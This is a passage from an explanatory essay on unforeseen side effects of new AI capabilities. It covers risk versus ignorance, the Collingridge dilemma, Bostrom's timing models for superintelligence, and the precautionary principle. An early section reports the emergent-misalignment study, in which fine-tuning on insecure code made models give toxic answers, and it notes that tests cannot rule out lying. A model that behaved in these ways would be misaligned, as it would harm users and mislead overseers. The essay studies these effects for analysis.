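# Unanticipated side effects of developing new AI capabilities: how they are weighed, and how the order of development matters

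## What unanticipated side effects are and why they are hard to weigh

A developer trains a language model to write better code, and the model also becomes better at attacking software. Finding a flaw in a program is much the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it.

A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not its developers meant it to. An unanticipated side effect is a consequence of building or using a capability that its developers neither intended nor foresaw. The coding example also illustrates dual use, where the same capability serves both harmful and beneficial ends. Dual use and surprise often occur together, but if a developer builds a tool knowing it has a harmful use, the harm from that use is not unanticipated.

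Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by researchers and companies from China and elsewhere, sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power for the frontier. In its definition, the boundary moves with technical progress and with the tools, permissions and surroundings that people give a model, so a system can gain abilities after training ends. The definition also mentions major risks that are hard to anticipate fully.

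### Where the surprises come from

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs improve. Because developers do not program each skill directly, they test the trained model to find out what it can do, and sometimes they find an ability that nobody trained for. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from a European think tank, gives the examples of answering questions in Farsi and doing complex arithmetic, which appeared or improved sharply when developers made models larger. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that their employer, Anthropic, did not explicitly train its model for the attacking skill in the coding case either. Other behaviour is found only after release. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days, and over time people typed things that no engineer at OpenAI, its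 developer, had thought to try. Two researchers discovered that a request to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" made the system define the word "distribute". This behaviour was harmless, but OpenAI did not know about it when it released the system.

Training can also change how a model behaves in areas the training did not cover. In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, which means they trained finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were answers containing code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to general questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it did not arise when the code was secure or when the examples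 presented the insecure code as teaching material. These controls are evidence against the simplest explanation, that any further training on code spoils a model. Because the change was in what the models tended to do, a list of their abilities drawn up beforehand would have given no warning of it.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that Betley's group found this effect by accident. It argues that researchers should look for the cause in the training data and how it relates to what the original model had already learned, rather than explaining the behaviour as if the model had a personality. If researchers can find the cause this way, developers might one day screen a dataset for this kind of problem before using it.

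Other effects on society appear only with wide use, so no laboratory test of a model will show them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "systemic risks" for dangers that come from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisations and social structures, rather than directly from what a system can do. The report gives a figure of at least 700 million weekly users for the leading systems, so the conditions for such effects exist. The World Internet Conference sees these effects building up gradually in employment and education.

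In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein argues that many institutions work because people pursue a proxy goal that stays roughly in line with the real one. American presidential candidates, for example, pursue electoral votes, and the system is healthy as long as winning votes has something to do with governing well. When candidates become very efficient at winning votes, that connection weakens, because lying and sabotage win votes too. AI makes many such pursuits more efficient at the same time, so Sohl-Dickstein expects institutions that depended on inefficiency without anyone realizing it to fail together. His argument is an analogy with overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, and he offers no measurements from society at large. He also says that five years earlier he would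 have guessed that making commissioned art would be one of the last human tasks machines took over, and it turned out to be one of the first.

Side effects can also be good, as when a model unexpectedly learns Farsi. The gains that make a model better at exploiting software flaws also make it better at patching them. Sohl-Dickstein's essay lists many fears about AI, yet he expects it to do far more good than harm. Holding back a capability for fear of unknown harms therefore also holds back some unknown benefits.

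### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The usual way to weigh an action is by its expected value: list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. The method suits *risk* in the strict sense, where the person deciding knows both the possible outcomes and their odds. Under *uncertainty* that person knows the outcomes but not the odds, a distinction that the economist Frank Knight made famous in 1921. Under *ignorance* the list of outcomes itself is incomplete. (Everyday usage is looser. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, whether or not anyone can put figures on either.)

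Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a capability. The values below are invented and the units arbitrary.

| Outcome | Value | Probability under risk | Probability under uncertainty | Probability under ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capability works as hoped | +100 | 0.9 | 1 − p | unknown |
| A harm on the list occurs | −300 | 0.1 | p | unknown |
| Something not on the list occurs | unknown | 0 | 0 | unknown |
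| **Expected value** | | **+60** | **100 − 400p** | **no answer** |

Under risk, the sum is 90 − 30 = 60, so the developer should release. Under uncertainty, the sum is 100 − 400p, which is positive as long as p is below 0.25, so the developer can focus on whether the harm is more or less likely than one in four. Under ignorance, the developer can't complete the calculation because the bottom row has no value to multiply. The figures above it are also suspect, since probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 leave no room for any other outcome.

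Someone could fill the gap with a guess. If the unlisted outcome has a probability of 0.01 and a value V, the total becomes 59.4 + 0.01V, which is negative when V is below −5,940. The decision then depends on the value of an event that nobody can describe, and V might just as well be a large positive number. Past experience can inform the guess, though. David Collingridge, who wrote about controlling technology, thought that people could avoid big mistakes by studying a class of similar past decisions, even while they knew little about the new technology. Such experience can suggest how often new technologies go wrong, but it is a much weaker guide to how badly a technology with few precedents might go wrong.

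For AI models the incomplete list is a practical problem. CFG points out that a test can prove that an ability exists but not that it is absent, and compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are. If a model lies once in a hundred tests, the testers know that it can lie. If it never lies, they know only that it did not lie in those hundred scenarios. Even on the generous assumption that later use resembles the tests, a model that lies in 3% of cases would pass all hundred about one time in twenty. Testers also have to think of lying before they can test for it, so a side effect that nobody anticipated may have no test at all.

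### Merton on unforeseen consequences

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why plans have results that nobody expected. People lack knowledge, often because finding out would take more time and effort than they can spare. They make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. They want the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else might follow, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their values may require an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which encouraged workers to organise and so helped prevent that misery.

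Better testing helps with lack of knowledge and with some errors. It helps much less when a developer is in a hurry and may not read the relevant warning already on file. Self-defeating predictions make it harder to learn from past alarms, because a warning that people heed looks mistaken afterwards. Merton also cautioned against assuming that unforeseen results are undesirable.

### The Collingridge dilemma

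In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that people can easily steer or stop a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

A technology becomes harder to control as other arrangements grow up around it and come to depend on it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. One of his examples was electricity supply. Planners expected demand to grow and built large power stations as a precaution. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand grew as a result. Each time this happened, the existing system seemed safe and the alternatives reckless.

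*Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment* (Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2018) puts ignorance and irreversibility at the centre of the dilemma, rather than the choice between acting early and acting late. Acting early also carries a risk that the short version of the dilemma leaves out, because rules can be hard to undo too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments dealing with AI, in which waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

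Collingridge recommended decisions with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. He also advised keeping several options open and avoiding large fixed investments. He identified long lead times, large units, heavy capital and specialised infrastructure as warning signs, based on case studies of high-rise building, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Frontier AI shows at least heavy capital and specialised infrastructure, given that companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A company can still switch off an individual model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Reversibility therefore depends on how a developer releases a capability as well as on what the capability is.

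### When waiting is worth something

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." A two-period example shows when this benefit exists. Suppose each period of using a new capability yields +50 if the capability is benign, which has a probability of 0.8, and −150 if it is harmful, which has a probability of 0.2. One period of use is worth 40 − 30 = 10 on average. The developer can release now, or wait one period and then decide.

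| Can the developer withdraw it? | Does information arrive after one period? | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 20 | **40** |
| No | No | **20** | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | **50** | 40 |
| Yes | No | **20** | 10 |

If the release is irreversible, releasing now yields an average of 10 in each of two periods, for a total of 20. Waiting gives up the first period, but if the developer learns the truth in the meantime, it releases only a benign capability and collects 0.8 × 50 = 40. Without that information, waiting just loses 10. If the developer can withdraw the capability, it should release at once, collect an average of 10 in the first period, and continue only if it learns that the capability is benign, for a total of 50. Waiting is better in only one row of the table, where information will arrive and the release cannot be undone.

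Reversibility is a matter of degree, and Collingridge's control cost can be included in the calculation. If withdrawing a harmful capability costs an amount c, releasing now is worth 50 − 0.2c, and waiting becomes the better choice once c exceeds 50. Withdrawal also does not repair damage already done. If the loss in a harmful first period rises from 150 to 400, the value of releasing now falls from 50 to zero, even if withdrawal costs nothing. The World Internet Conference similarly advises developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and to keep the means of rollback and shutdown, where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. For frequent, fast-spreading harms, it emphasizes quick response.

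The example assumes that waiting is enough to produce information. Some information may come from studying the capability in the laboratory. But if it comes only from use, a developer who waits learns nothing, and the case for waiting disappears. Institutions can also block information. Genus and Stirling describe the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Under ignorance, nobody can supply the figure of 0.2 on which the calculation depends. People who accept this reasoning can still disagree about what to do, because they have different views on what would be lost by delaying, where knowledge comes from, and which mistakes allow a second attempt.

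That disagreement has produced four positions. One group would build new capabilities soon, because the benefits include saving lives that would be lost to delay. A second would go slowly until researchers know more about the harms, because some may be irreversible. A third would deploy capabilities to learn what goes wrong, because they think studying them in advance will not reveal it. A fourth would change the order of development, delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach known as differential technological development.

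## The case for building soon, because delay also costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. People who want to build soon argue that if a new capability would prevent many of those deaths, then people will die during any delay who could have been saved, and these deaths should be weighed against the harms of building it. Many of these proponents accept that new capabilities may bring terrible harms, but they deny that waiting is safe.

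The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in detail in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and in 2002 he argued for differential technological development. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at almost every kind of thinking, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses them. The argument does not depend on the exact boundary between the two. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

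Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Other writers have compared it to Russian roulette, but a roulette player can put the gun down, while the patient has no safe option. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up, and the patient can expect to live only several more months. The operation may kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health. The disease is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as a certain condition lasts. The operation is a step risk, which is faced once, in making a particular transition.

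The comparison fits people who are already alive, since all of them will die without some medical breakthrough. It fits humanity as a whole less well, because new generations replace the old. Bostrom takes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of existing people. He leaves analysis from an impersonal standpoint, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work.

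### The simplest model

Suppose people must choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If they never launch it, they live another L₀ years on average. If they launch it, everyone dies immediately with probability p, and otherwise they live another L₁ years. Launching gives an expected (1 − p) × L₁ years, which is more than L₀ when

p < 1 − L₀ / L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For L₁, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone with that constant risk would live 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. The threshold is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people can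 expect anyway.

If success added only 20 years, L₁ would be 60 and the threshold would be 33.3%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, this threshold would rise to 66.7% and the other to 98.6%.

When a reader described 97% as an acceptable level of risk under the model, Bostrom replied that this description risked being highly misleading. The figure is the risk above which launching no longer raises life expectancy under these assumptions, and the model ignores both the distribution of gains and the falling value of extra years. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people alive today can expect longer lives if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the version he posted for online discussion, he calls it "plausible". "Plausible" fits the evidence better because the paper's inputs are assumptions.

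### How long to wait for more safety research

People could also launch later. In the next model, safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while a constant 2.5% of people die each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk outweighs the deaths during the delay.

If launching carries a 50% risk and each year of research cuts that risk by a tenth, waiting a year removes 5 percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have given each of them a 50% chance of being saved, so the delay loses about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year removes 1.9 points and loses 2.5% × 81%, or about 2.0 points, so it is time to launch.

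In general, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Launch once risk is below |
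|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | 97% |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | no wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

If research makes no progress, waiting gains nothing. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense between these extremes, when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

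The model's constant death rate overstates the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the eight billion people alive. The model uses 2.5% a year from the start. At 0.8%, the same formula puts the launch point near 6% for research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about eleven years. The right wait lies between the two, because the death rate among people alive today starts near 0.8% and will rise as they age.

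Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is a 3% discount rate, which means that people care less about a year of life the further away it is. In the simplest model, this shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and 40 years to about 18, so the 97% threshold falls to about 44%. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good. The third makes each added year worth less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. For this, Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which the value of x years grows as x to the power of 0.74.

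| Assumptions, added one at a time (risk falls 10% a year) | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing value of added years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or ill may not live to see a later, safer launch, and someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose. On a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, this favours launching earlier. The opposite follows if a life is roughly complete at seventy, since the young would then have much to lose from a failed launch and the old little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects that idea, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over,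 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their remaining time, but it does not suggest that they would risk it.

### Fast development, then a short pause

The model so far has assumed that safety research advances at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could study the real system, test it in confined settings and use its abilities in their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and very slow progress after that.

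A pause just after AGI arrives therefore reduces risk more than a pause of the same length at any other time. In many of the settings he tries, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. If people can also speed up the phase before AGI, they often should, since they reach the productive period sooner and fewer people die in the meantime. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The result depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress, which he argues for but does not measure. If researchers could learn just as quickly from earlier, weaker systems, one of the two reasons for hurrying would disappear.

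Another version of the model includes safety tests. The planner does not know the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the system is tested, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can seldom distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best plan is to launch earlier after repeated passes and later after failures, instead of setting a date in advance. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

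He also lists ways in which a pause could do harm:

- If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Work may move to secret programmes or less careful countries, and an exemption for national security may move it into the military.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances in a dangerous jump when the pause ends.
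- A temporary ban may become permanent, or governments may build an oppressive apparatus to enforce it.

The risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. A developer that is ahead can use its lead to take extra precautions, and its pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this form relatively attractive, though he puts the current lead at only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to become bureaucratic or continue after it is no longer needed. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad, but only with strict enforcement, which has its own dangers. He does not estimate how likely any of these failures are. He adds that calls for a pause might do some good even if they fail, for example by attracting money to safety research.

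### Longer lives and higher consumption

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. The figures here come from the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction, a number that Jones says he made up. People should stop using it when the growth is no longer worth the danger to their lives. At these rates, that happens when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. Estimates for the United States value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000.

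How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total extinction risk has reached about one in three. When γ is 2, extra consumption loses value much faster and cannot lift wellbeing above a fixed ceiling. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start in either case, because they should stop once a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, and it is already worth six times.

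The second model has a single extinction risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting for each of three benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

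When γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because wellbeing cannot pass the ceiling. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk to 29%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so the gain from medicine does not shrink as people get richer. When γ is 2 or more, the case for accepting large risks therefore depends on AI that keeps people alive, since AI that only makes them richer justifies much less risk.

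Jones leaves out the option of waiting while research lowers the risk. Houlden adds this option in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's work. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. In the corrected results, some pauses are worthwhile.

### The exclusion of future people

Extinction would also prevent every later life. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from an impersonal standpoint, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the risk from superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. It counts those dangers as the harm from delay, instead of individual deaths, which are much more frequent.

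Suppose, for illustration, that other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year until the launch and none afterwards, while research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year. Replacing the 2.5% death rate with 0.1%, the formula above gives a launch point of about 1% instead of 19%. From a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about 29 years. An impersonal standpoint still allows some risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and thought that selfish actors should accept more.

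Even a modest concern for later generations would justify a longer wait. In Bostrom's basic model, if the initial risk is 50% and research cuts it by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and life expectancy is 774 years. If people gave up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

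The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects strongly to leaving future people out. He calls the statement of limits in Bostrom's paper a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation while readers act on it. In reply to similar complaints from other readers, Bostrom says that he would not endorse the person-affecting standpoint as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He also points out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. They do, but people can give future generations less weight without being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom concedes that people may well quote the paper without its qualifications, and the wording makes this easy, since he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding "for people alive today".

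Another reader noticed that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of everyone dying as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would find the second monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to judge a lottery that kills people differently from a decision to let technology advance, but he did not address the point about survivors. Jones acknowledges that his own model has the same feature, and says that many people's instinct to treat extinction as worse could justify more caution.

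### Long life, distribution and consent

At least in the simplest model, the threshold depends less than it seems on the assumption that success brings 1,400 years of life. If a successful launch has only a one in ten chance of bringing such long lives, and people otherwise live their usual 40 years, the threshold is still 77%. At one in a hundred, it falls to 25%. A delay in the benefits matters even less. If the new medicine took 20 years to arrive after the launch, the threshold would be about 95%.

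A better objection is that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to do 50 years of safety research before launching superintelligence, since most people could expect to live that long. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results compare superintelligence with a future in which medicine does not improve.

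An average also doesn't show who benefits. If only one person in ten received the new treatments, average life expectancy would still rise as long as the risk was below 77%. But the other nine would share the risk and gain no extra years, so any risk at all would lower their life expectancy. Bostrom's paper discusses differences in age, health and wealth, but in his models everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life.

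Häggström argues that people's actual preferences should count too, and that a launch should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects most people to refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. When another reader complained that it left no room for the patient's own wishes, Bostrom answered that a patient normally makes the final decision, and that an analysis can inform whoever decides. He also expects that the real decision will not be made through the most legitimate processes available. The surgery comparison is therefore incomplete, because a patient risks only their own life, while a developer that launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including those who would do better to wait.

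### Harms that nobody has listed

Bostrom's models include only one kind of catastrophe, in which everyone dies. The planner knows the probability of this catastrophe or, in the version with tests, the seven values that probability might have. This is risk or uncertainty in the strict sense. A side effect that nobody has thought of is a case of ignorance, which the models leave out.

Some of the missing outcomes could follow a launch that seemed to succeed. Bostrom assumes that life after a successful launch has positive value. If people lived 1,400 years at a tenth of today's quality of life, the threshold would fall from 97% to 71%. Suppose there is also a probability y that people survive for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as life today is good. If p is the probability of extinction, launching is then worthwhile only if p + 2y is below 97%, so each percentage point of that outcome counts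 as much as two points of extinction. Longer lives make success more valuable, but they also make a lasting mistake worse. The calculation also leaves out unlisted benefits, which would raise the threshold.

It is also unclear how an unlisted harm should affect the waiting time. The models assume that research steadily lowers the whole risk, but researchers cannot work directly on a problem that nobody has noticed. Waiting longer than the tables suggest would help only if research could reveal the problem before people encountered it in use. The models also assume a single worldwide launch, which rules out learning from small releases. Other economic models allow gradual adoption and let people slow down when damage may be irreversible.

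Most decisions about AI capabilities are much smaller than the decision to launch superintelligence. The daily toll of 170,000 deaths counts against a delay only to the extent that the delayed capability would have prevented those deaths. Holding back a better coding model for a month would lead to five million deaths only if it also held back medicine that would have prevented them.

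## The case for going slowly until the harms are better known

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to be wary of invention in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it, and they cannot put it back.

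Bostrom shows why they cannot by changing one fact about nuclear physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose instead that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He could persuade colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. If a government closed the physics departments, the dismissed researchers would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass and metal. AI is similar in one respect, since switching off a model does not erase the knowledge of how to train another.

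### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world with three features:

- States cannot monitor and stop individuals reliably enough to prevent nearly every serious crime.
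- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world output for more than a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

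He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Bostrom's label | What the technology does | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Gives powerful actors a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that reward whichever side strikes first |
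| Type-2b | Gives a great many people an incentive to do a little damage each | Global warming several times more severe than the real one |
| Type-0 | Carries a hidden danger that careful people overlook | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into another form of matter |

The hidden danger is closest to an unanticipated side effect, and nuclear history has a real example on a smaller scale. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American scientists calculated that the bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in it would react. Both reacted, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A decade earlier, other scientists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in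 the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the earlier one.

All this is a weaker argument for slowing down than it may seem. Bostrom thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. Caution by a single developer would do little about the first three dangers in the table. It could help with a hidden danger, but only if less careful developers did not then rush in. Bostrom's general solution is extremely effective policing, probably with constant surveillance of everyone, together with strong global governance. He acknowledges that this could make totalitarian rule more likely, and does not say whether the protection would be worth that risk.

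Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are beneficial technologies and black balls are catastrophic ones. Drawing more slowly doesn't change what is in the urn. If nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it, a slower pace only postpones a bad draw. That has some value, since people live in the meantime, but it also postpones the beneficial technologies. The stronger reasons for delay are that society may become better at handling dangerous inventions, or that people may find clues to a ball's colour before they draw it. Bostrom mentions both possibilities but doesn't estimate how much a given delay would help.

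### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a much older rule for acting before the evidence is complete, the precautionary principle, which comes in several versions. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists adopted in 1998, is stronger. It is not limited to serious or irreversible damage, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public. Other strong versions would forbid an activity until scientists show that the damage will not occur.

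In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm leads to more research, better evidence to public disclosure, and strong evidence to regulation. He rejects the strong version because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all.

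Suppose a regulator must decide whether to release an AI model that finds flaws in hospital software. Releasing it may help criminals attack hospitals, but blocking it may leave flaws unfixed that criminals find by other means. A rule against any step not proven safe would forbid both options. Appealing to unforeseen harms doesn't settle the choice, because deciding not to build something can also have unforeseen consequences.

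Sunstein attributes the precautionary principle's appeal to how people think about risk. They dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, tend to believe nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect how unlikely an outcome is and overlook the wider effects of regulation. A ban on a new capability can look safe because the people the capability would have helped are hard to identify. This explains well why some bans look safer than they are, but it does not establish that any particular ban is a mistake, since some options really are much more dangerous than others.

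### Limiting precaution to the worst harms

One reply, which Sunstein himself developed, keeps the principle but applies it only to harms that are catastrophic or irreversible. When regulators do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that they hold back and give up some benefits to keep the "option" of preventing it later, when more is known. This is the option value in the two-period example, where waiting was better only if information would arrive and the release could not be undone.

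In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) recommends special precautions against the worst case when the harm could be catastrophic, and gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And officials may be unable to assign probabilities to the outcomes. When they can't, Sunstein argues in *Averting Catastrophe*, they may need the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

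Maximin works when only one option can end in disaster. If releasing a biology model might help somebody start a pandemic, and withholding it might leave a natural pandemic without a vaccine, both options have a terrible worst case, and Sunstein's objection to the broad principle applies again. The rule also requires a list of outcomes to compare. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* discusses maximin under uncertainty, but under ignorance the worst outcome may be missing from the list.

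The argument from irreversibility needs limits as well, because death from an untreated disease is just as irreversible as death from a new technology. The narrower principle is still useful, since it supports more caution about open-weight releases than about a feature that a developer can withdraw overnight. But deciding how long to wait also requires comparing the value of what people learn during a delay with the value of what they lose.

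### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) make this comparison for an economy with many sectors, all of which start with an old, safe technology. A new technology can replace it in any sector and improves faster, but may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors using the new technology will be unable to switch back. One of their examples is schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after learning that the models harm students.

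The table lists the symbols, with the values Acemoglu and Lensman use for illustration. It leaves out a symbol for how well the new technology suits each sector, which they set to 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O, Q_N | Yearly output of a sector with the old or the new technology | Equal at the start |
| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth of Q_O and Q_N | 2% for the old, 2.6% or 3.8% for the new |
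| ρ | Discount rate, by which people value later output less | 4% a year |
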